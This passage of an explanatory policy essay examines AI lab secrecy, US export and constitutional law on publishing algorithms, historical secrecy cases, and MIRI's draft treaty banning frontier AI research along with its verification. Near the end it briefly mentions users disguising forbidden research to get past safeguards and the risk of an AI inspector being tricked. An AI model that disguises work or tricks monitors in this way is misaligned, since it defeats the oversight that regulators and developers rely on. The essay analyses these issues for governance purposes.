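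Employees may still have taken something. The case ended before a trial, and the judge ruled only on whether xAI had connected its former employees' alleged conduct to OpenAI. A company in xAI's position knows that its engineers have left and that a competitor is doing well, but it usually can't look inside the competitor to find out why.

Exit procedures at ISL2 and separate confidentiality agreements for each compartment at ISL3 may make people more careful. Compartments probably help more, because they limit how much each person knows when they leave. Aschenbrenner warned in 2024 that, without them, a foreign laboratory could offer $100 million to someone who knew all of a company's secrets.

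### Reasoning models and what a product reveals

A laboratory can also lose its advantage without losing any files or staff. OpenAI kept o1's training method secret, but DeepSeek followed within months with its own reasoning model, R1. Brundage describes R1's approach as similar to the one OpenAI had demonstrated, in which reinforcement learning leads the model to write longer and more useful chains of reasoning before it answers.

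No theft is publicly known. DeepSeek might have trained on o1's answers, but Brundage had not seen conclusive proof of this. He also notes that R1 still did worse than OpenAI's best models on various benchmarks.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the idea of reasoning models as an example of an insight that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer. Anyone who used o1 could tell that it worked on a problem for a while before answering, and that this made it better at mathematics. Competitors then knew that the approach worked and roughly what to try, which could save them months of failed experiments, though they still had to work out how to train such a model. OpenAI may therefore have kept its exact training method secret and still lost most of its advantage.

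None of the five levels would prevent this, because they protect only what happens inside the laboratory, and o1 was on sale. A company could keep such a model for its own use, but it would give up the revenue from selling it. Secrecy is more useful for an insight that customers can't see, such as a way of training an equally good model for a third of the cost.

### Secrets at trading firms

Aschenbrenner thinks laboratories can keep even secrets that take little time to explain. He cites quantitative trading firms such as Jane Street, which use mathematical models to buy and sell securities. A number of people at these firms told him that in an hour they could explain enough for a competitor to wipe out their firm's advantage, yet the firms have kept their secrets and their profits.

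If that is true, a secret short enough to say aloud doesn't always leak. But Aschenbrenner doesn't name his sources, and people who work at a firm may overrate its secrets. A firm's continued profits might come from fast computers or good staff rather than secret ideas. Selection is also a problem, because firms that lost their secrets may have shrunk or closed, and nobody would now use them as examples.

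Trading firms also have an easier task. They don't need to let millions of people use the model that makes their money, so outsiders have less to learn from. Aschenbrenner offers them as evidence only about ordinary industrial espionage, and he thinks stopping a determined state would take government help.

He also estimates that only dozens of people at a laboratory need the key details of a given breakthrough, even if more have to know the basic idea. That would make vetting and monitoring much easier. For a breakthrough like reasoning models, though, the basic idea is a large part of what a competitor wants.

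### What secrecy costs

Aschenbrenner argues that slowing American research by 10% would be worthwhile if it kept the results from China. A simple model supports him. Suppose followers get every idea T months after the leader has it, so the leader's advantage is T months of its own progress. If secrecy cuts the leader's speed to 90% and lengthens the delay to T′, the advantage becomes 0.9 × T′. The leader gains if:

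T′ > T / 0.9

If the delay is four months, secrecy has to lengthen it by only about two weeks to make up for slowing the leader down. If secrecy halved the leader's speed, it would have to double the delay to eight months.

The model assumes that followers only copy, but a competitor that does its own research is a bigger problem. Suppose a company is four months ahead of a rival that would normally progress at the same speed. If secrecy slows the company by 10% and doesn't slow the rival, the company loses 1.2 months of its lead each year and falls behind after a little over three years. If secrecy halves the company's speed, the lead is gone in eight months.

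This explains much of the disagreement between Aschenbrenner and Brundage. Aschenbrenner wants all American laboratories to accept the same restrictions, so that none falls behind the others. Brundage is thinking about competing companies that have to pay for their own security. He expects research to slow down when fewer people can look at each problem, and he thinks protecting a large share of algorithmic secrets would be too costly. He would concentrate on weights, although he thinks some secrets are worth protecting for a while. Both men's percentages are illustrations, since neither measures how much a given level of secrecy slows research.

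Secrecy can also keep safety methods from people who would use them, because the same technique may be both a safety method and a commercial secret. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues credit reinforcement learning from human feedback with making models more usable and better aligned, meaning better at doing what people intend. If its inventors had kept it secret, competitors' models would have been less useful and probably worse behaved.

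Secrecy also makes outside checks harder, because an independent tester can try out a finished model but can't look for mistakes in a training method they aren't allowed to see. Compartments could also exclude the laboratory's own safety researchers. The RAND scheme includes whistleblower protection from ISL2 onwards, but an employee who sees only one part of a project may not realise there is anything to report. A laboratory could give a few safety staff access to every compartment, but at ISL5 this would conflict with the rule that people in the most sensitive compartments work in only one.

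Secrecy could also improve safety by preserving a developer's lead. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one or two years would give a careful developer time to make very powerful AI safe, while a lead of one or two months would leave no time for caution. The benefit depends on the leader using the time for safety work, and laboratories' recent leads have lasted only a few months.

A laboratory could limit these drawbacks by keeping fewer secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that techniques applied after the main training run may deserve extra attention, because they are inexpensive and a small team could use them to make a public model more dangerous. One boundary they propose separates insights specific to dangerous capabilities from those that improve AI in general. A laboratory could then guard a few techniques and still publish methods that make models safer. But researchers who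 find a dangerous technique would have to recognise the danger before discussing it with colleagues, because the laboratory cannot make those colleagues forget it.

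## Restricting research and publication by law or treaty

A laboratory can keep its own staff from disclosing a method, but it cannot stop a university group elsewhere from working out the same method and posting it online. A government would have to make the research or its publication illegal to restrict people who never signed a confidentiality agreement, and it would need other governments to do the same to restrict people abroad.

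### What American law already reaches

Under US export rules, an engineer in California who explains a controlled technology to a foreign colleague at the next desk is exporting it to the colleague's country, and their employer may need a licence. The Commerce Department could add training methods to its list of controlled technologies. But its rules don't apply to anything that somebody has made available to the public without restrictions, according to *§ 734.7 Published* from its export bureau, BIS. The government's online copy of the regulations, eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, still contained this exclusion in August 2026.

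Another exclusion, in BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, covers the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish. If a company decides to keep a result to itself, the rules can apply again. Oddly, a company might need a licence to explain a secret training method to one foreign employee, but not to publish it worldwide. The rules therefore help laboratories keep their methods secret but do almost nothing to stop them from publishing.

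The Commerce Department could try to narrow the exclusion for published material by adding an exception for training code. The exclusion already has exceptions for some encryption software and for files that let a machine make gun parts. The law behind the rules also allows "interim controls" on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Harvard Law Review reports that the department cited this power in its 2026 order restricting Anthropic's models. Interim controls would probably be the quickest way to restrict a newly discovered algorithm, if its discoverers hadn't published it yet.

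The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government forbid patent applicants to disclose their inventions. Scher and colleagues count hundreds of secrecy orders on cryptography over the decades. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, received one for a cipher device, and the government withdrew it within months, after his university protested. The act can't stop someone who publishes without applying for a patent, as an AI researcher in a hurry would.

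The Atomic Energy Act imposes the broadest restrictions. It treats information about designing nuclear weapons or producing their fuel as "Restricted Data" from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen working from public sources. In 2001 the US Energy Department used this law to classify a laser process for enriching uranium that a private Australian company had developed. A similar law for AI could cover someone who discovered an algorithm independently and wanted to publish it, but Congress would have to pass it.

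The government can also put pressure on companies informally. In June 2026 the White House set up a voluntary review of powerful models before release. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes this review and argues that the threat of export controls makes it not fully voluntary. Such pressure works on a few large companies with a lot to lose, but it would work less well on a graduate student with a finished paper.

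### Prior restraint and code as speech

An American law against publishing algorithms would also have to comply with the First Amendment. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, orders that block publication in advance, and presume them unconstitutional.

The closest precedent is *United States v. Progressive* (1979). Howard Morland, a journalist without a security clearance, had used public sources and interviews to work out roughly how a hydrogen bomb functions, and the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print his article. The government argued that the article contained Restricted Data, regardless of where Morland had found the information. Judge Robert Warren accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but he blocked publication because he thought it might help a medium-sized country build a bomb sooner.

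The ban lasted about six months. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter from another amateur, Charles Hansen, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article in November. As Scher and colleagues point out, the courts therefore never settled whether the "born secret" rule is constitutional. A judge might well block publication of an algorithm that seemed as dangerous as a hydrogen bomb, but that danger would be much harder to show in advance if the algorithm had only worked on toy problems.

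In *Bernstein*, by contrast, an appeals panel ruled against a restriction on publishing software. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program, and the government told him he needed an arms export licence. He sued in 1995, and the panel ruled for him two to one in 1999. It held that source code is speech when cryptographers use it to explain their ideas, but didn't decide that all software is speech. The panel also objected that officials had too much discretion and no firm deadlines, and that applicants couldn't challenge a refusal in court.

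EFF, a digital rights group that backed Bernstein, now makes the same argument against export controls on AI. The ruling is famous but has limited weight as precedent, because the court withdrew it to rehear the case and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. Another appeals court held in 2000 that source code is protected speech. In 2001, a third appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed.

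A government would therefore have a better chance of restricting a working training program than a paper explaining it. But restricting the program would help little if the algorithm is short, since a good programmer could write the program from the paper.

The Justice Department's lawyers had seen these problems much earlier. In 1978 its Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality Under the First Amendment of ITAR Restrictions on Public Cryptography* that requiring a licence to share cryptographic ideas was unconstitutional without meaningful safeguards. Its 1981 opinion on new export rules for technical data, *Constitutionality of Proposed Revisions of the Export Administration Regulations*, says that a law that punishes disclosure afterwards could cover far more than a licensing system. Another opinion that year, *Constitutionality of the Proposed Revision of the International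 Traffic in Arms Regulations*, accepts licensing for exporters who arrange to help a foreign enterprise acquire or use a technology. The government can therefore more easily restrict a consultant who teaches a foreign company a method than a scientist who publishes it.

Punishing someone for publishing an algorithm is easier to defend in court than blocking publication beforehand, but nobody can withdraw the algorithm once it is out, so such a law would have to work by deterrence.

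The MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* examines a system for classifying AI research and concludes that the First Amendment may protect algorithms to some degree without ruling out regulation. The team calls the paper a starting point, since the subject is outside its expertise. Congress also hasn't clearly given any agency the legal authority needed to run such a system. A treaty wouldn't remove these obstacles, because a treaty can't override the Constitution.

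### Fission, bird flu and smallpox

In early 1939, soon after scientists learned that uranium atoms could split, the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues in the United States and France to keep certain measurements secret. These measurements showed whether a splitting atom released enough neutrons to split others, which would make a bomb possible. Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris did not, and published its results in March and April. Szilard and Fermi then published theirs. Within days of the April paper, two scientists in Hamburg wrote to the German military about nuclear explosives.

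A second attempt in 1940 went better, when American physicists persuaded journals to send papers on uranium to a committee before printing them. The discoverers of plutonium withheld their results until 1946. Fermi also held back a measurement showing that pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists tested impure graphite, got a misleading result, and relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce, although historians disagree about how much this delayed them.

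In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on fission. He took this as a sign that the research was important and wrote to Stalin urging him to start work on a bomb. A foreign government would likewise learn from a sudden ban on one kind of AI paper which research to look into.

Voluntary secrecy about nuclear research failed in 1939 because one group refused to take part, but it worked in 1940 because few people could do the research and most of them feared the same enemy. Secrecy also needed only to delay the rest of the world, since building a bomb took enormous factories as well as knowledge.

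In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. In December a US advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the key details. The board wanted the full papers to go to scientists with a good reason to see them, but the government had no workable system for this. Fouchier had already presented his results at a conference. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions and supported publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers had appeared by the end of June.

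The Dutch government also treated Fouchier's paper as an export and made him get a licence before he could send it to *Science*. He applied under protest and received the licence. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeal court set that ruling aside two years later without deciding whether he had needed a licence.

The board acted after the teams had done the experiments and written them up, when many people already knew the results. The US government later moved its main checks to when researchers apply for funding. A similar check on AI research would mean judging a method before anyone knows how well it works.

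Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, asks people who favour publishing the algorithms and weights of human-level AI whether they would publish the DNA sequence of an extremely dangerous virus. He expects them to say no. Critics reply that the US National Institutes of Health publishes the smallpox genome in a public database. The genome has about 186,000 letters, which at two bits each comes to 46.5 KB, slightly less than the GPT-2 training program *train_gpt2.c*.

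The critics are right that scientists have published something this dangerous, the smallpox genome, and nobody is known to have used it in an attack in the three decades since. Others think that publishing it was a mistake too. It has caused no disaster partly because turning the sequence into a virus requires making the DNA and assembling it, which takes skill and equipment. The World Health Organization doesn't allow laboratories outside the two official stores to hold more than a fifth of the smallpox genome, and many companies that make DNA check their orders. Even with these barriers, Canadian researchers reported in 2017 that they had built horsepox, a related virus, from mail-order DNA for about $100,000.

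Smallpox is good evidence that publishing dangerous information can be tolerable while the materials are hard to get. Today's AI methods have a similar barrier because they need large clusters of chips. That barrier would largely disappear for a short, general algorithm that ran on a gaming PC, as it would for a virus that anyone could print at home.

### Making publication a crime

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, want governments to make it illegal to conduct or publish research into more powerful and efficient AI algorithms. They explain why in "Why a research ban?", an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A 2017 paper introduced the transformer and set off the development of today's language models. If another paper made it possible to train powerful AI on consumer hardware, they argue, governments would need much more oppressive controls,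 and those would fail sooner.

They accept that no law can stop scientists from thinking about algorithms, and that some might share results through an underground network. But they estimate that a ban on publication would deter nearly all corporations and perhaps 99.9% of people, a figure for which they give no source. Those not deterred would lose most of their funding, and police and intelligence agencies would deal with them.

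Yudkowsky had earlier proposed, in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a ceiling on training compute that governments would lower over the years to make up for more efficient algorithms. This wouldn't require censoring research, but the ceiling would soon be low enough to cover training on ordinary computers. An RTX 4090 gaming card, running for a year at 40% of its top speed, performs about 10^21 FLOP. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold a year, a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would have to drop to that level in a little over six years. If it fell tenfold a year, the ceiling would have to drop that far in three.

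### What MIRI's treaty would ban

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues puts a research ban alongside its limits on training compute. It names four areas of restricted research:

| Restricted research | What the ban is meant to prevent |
|---|---|
| Training methods that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable, or dramatically cheaper in compute | Dangerous models trained within the compute limit |
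| Distributed training outside monitored sites, and methods designed to get round the compute limits | Large runs on small, hidden clusters |
| Better ways of making AI chips | New factories that inspectors can't track |
| Faster or more efficient AI chips | Data centres small enough to hide |

The draft permits and encourages research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, if it doesn't make AI more capable in general. It defines training methods broadly enough to include better ways of choosing or generating training data, which may account for much of what people call algorithmic progress. The ban could also extend to other approaches, including brain-inspired AI, if they seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. That would cover the kind of algorithm Byrnes expects somebody to find.

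Restricted research would be either "controlled", meaning allowed under supervision, or prohibited. Countries would have to stop people within their borders from doing prohibited research. They also couldn't fund, teach, publish or otherwise assist it. Someone who made a prohibited discovery by accident would report it through a secure channel. The draft leaves penalties to each country but requires them to be a sufficient deterrent.

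A new international body, with a division for research controls, would set the boundaries of restricted research. Its director could change them immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless an executive council approved it. At first the council would consist of the United States and China, each with a veto, so in practice the two governments would jointly set the limits on computer science research in other countries.

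The hardest part is deciding which research counts as significant. A new way of arranging a network might save 5% of the compute in a small test and 90% in a large one, and many good methods start as mathematics or neuroscience. Governments mostly restrict research that is close to an application, so scientists can freely publish basic research on lasers, although some of it might one day make uranium enrichment cheaper. A ban that copied this approach would stop a company from announcing a method that halved training costs, but it might not stop someone from publishing the theory behind a new kind of AI, especially if, as Byrnes expects, the theory looks unimpressive until shortly before it works.

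### How inspectors would look for banned research

Scher and colleagues think the ban is workable partly because few people can push AI forward. Their estimates depend heavily on whom they count:

| Group | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| People whom the head of Amazon's AGI laboratory would trust with a very large compute budget to develop a frontier model | under 150 |
| Technical staff at leading AI companies | 5,000 |
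| People attending top AI conferences | 70,000 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | 1 million |
| People with at least basic technical knowledge of AI | millions to tens of millions |

American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do restricted research or now work in neighbouring fields, and would track their employment. They would also place auditors inside high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers and their families would get asylum and protection from retaliation. Researchers who lose their jobs under a ban may be tempted to join a secret project, so the draft cites a 1990s programme that paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work.

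Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, catalogues 28 methods that could help verify such restrictions. He expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the best ways to find secret projects. One model for rewarding whistleblowers is the US financial regulator's programme, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. He includes lie detectors as a possible extra check, although scientists haven't established that they are reliable.

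Scher is more hopeful about automated checks for known AI companies. An AI system could read a company's code and research notes and report only signs of a violation, so foreign inspectors wouldn't see its trade secrets. Inspectors would need to be sure the company showed the system all its code and couldn't trick it.

Under the treaty, approved training runs must use methods from an official list. Checking this doesn't depend on watching researchers, and someone who found a better method in secret couldn't use it openly on a large cluster. Scher considers this check especially valuable, but it wouldn't stop a method efficient enough to produce dangerous AI on a small, unmonitored cluster. It could also miss a new way of preparing data, which he says may be hard for inspectors to detect.

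If an agency suspected a secret site, it could request an inspection, and the host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. But the executive council must approve each inspection unanimously. With only the United States and China as members, either country could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both countries run their own intelligence operations. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand inspections that the host can't refuse, but no country has ever demanded one.

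### How much a ban would slow progress

Scher guesses that a credible criminal ban would cut effort on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls this figure speculative. How much the cut would slow progress depends on how much each researcher contributes. If progress is proportional to effort, a 90% cut would make progress ten times slower. But researchers often duplicate each other's work or try the most promising ideas first, so progress may slow by less. For example, it might scale with the square root of effort.

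Before a ban, at Ho's best guess of a tenfold improvement each year, it would take about 3.7 years until eight H100s running for a year could match a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A ban would lengthen this:

| Research effort that remains | Years, if speed is proportional to effort | Years, if speed depends on the square root of effort |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 10% | 37 | 12 |
| 1% | 370 | 37 |

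Even the lowest estimate under a ban, 12 years, would be a big gain for a government that relies on counting chips. An imperfect ban can still be useful against steady progress. The longest estimates aren't believable as forecasts, because a ban would have to last for centuries and chips would get cheaper.

The calculation does not help predict a sudden discovery by a few people. Yudkowsky and Soares say that it could take one more breakthrough, or five, before AI systems can build even smarter ones. Their figure of 0.1% undeterred would mean about 70 of the people who attend top conferences, or 10,000 of every 10 million people with basic knowledge of AI. About half of the innovations behind two recent models needed no more than eight H100s, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

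Other people may independently discover an algorithm that is being kept secret. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, invented essentially the encryption algorithm now known as RSA, which fits on a few lines. GCHQ kept it secret, but three researchers at MIT independently invented it four years later. A worldwide research ban would work better than one agency's secrecy because it would also discourage others from making the discovery.

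### Secret state programmes and the loss of safety research

A government could sign the treaty and continue the research in a military laboratory. The Soviet Union did this after joining the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1970s. It built up a secret weapons programme with tens of thousands of staff, and Western governments learned how large it was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. That convention had no inspections, so it was easier to break than MIRI's treaty would be, but an AI programme might need far fewer people and no dangerous materials.

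Barnett thinks the small number of top researchers would make violations of a ban easier to detect, because rivals might notice if several of them disappeared from public life. But researchers could move to a country that refuses to cooperate. A government that is complying with the ban may still refuse to open its classified programmes to foreigners, so its rivals can't tell whether it is cheating. Scher considers secret data centres the most difficult challenge, since people could use them to test ideas and to run AI systems that do research.

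A ban on algorithms could also slow the safety research it is meant to allow time for. MIRI wants the halt to last until researchers know how to make superintelligence safe. But many safety methods are training methods, and some, like reinforcement learning from human feedback, also make models more useful. Under the draft treaty, a researcher with a similar idea would have to convince officials that it didn't make AI significantly more capable. Scher suggests that researchers register their plans in advance and submit controlled work for review before publishing it, and he thinks automation could keep both steps quick. He also warns that badly designed restrictions could harm permitted research and that governments could misuse the monitoring for political repression.

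The draft allows exceptions to its compute limits for safety evaluations. Officials could go further and let safety researchers share restricted methods within a closed group. That would let more of the research continue, but the group would face the same problems that laboratories have in guarding their secrets.

### When AI systems do the research

Interviews and job records only work on people. In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought it wasn't obvious that existing AI systems could substantially advance progress toward superintelligence. By June 2026 Scher expected that AI systems would probably be doing a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time a treaty came into force.

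Today a secret project needs experts as well as chips. Once AI systems can replace the experts, it will need only the chips and a copy of a capable model. It wouldn't have to recruit anyone whose absence might be noticed, and few people would know enough to report it. It could also run many copies of the model at once. However, monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. Inspectors could read everything a model writes in a registered data centre, a level of surveillance no democracy would accept for its scientists.

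This works only where inspectors have access. A user might also disguise forbidden research as something harmless, as people already do to get past companies' safeguards. Scher considers letting chips run only approved models, but similar technical locks on films and music have a poor record.

He would rather stop developers from training such models at all. One option is to limit computer code to 5% of a model's training data and require the finished model to score below a set level on tests of AI research. But failing a test doesn't prove a model lacks an ability, and developers have strong commercial reasons to build models that write code.

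If such a model already exists, guarding its weights becomes part of keeping the algorithms from spreading.
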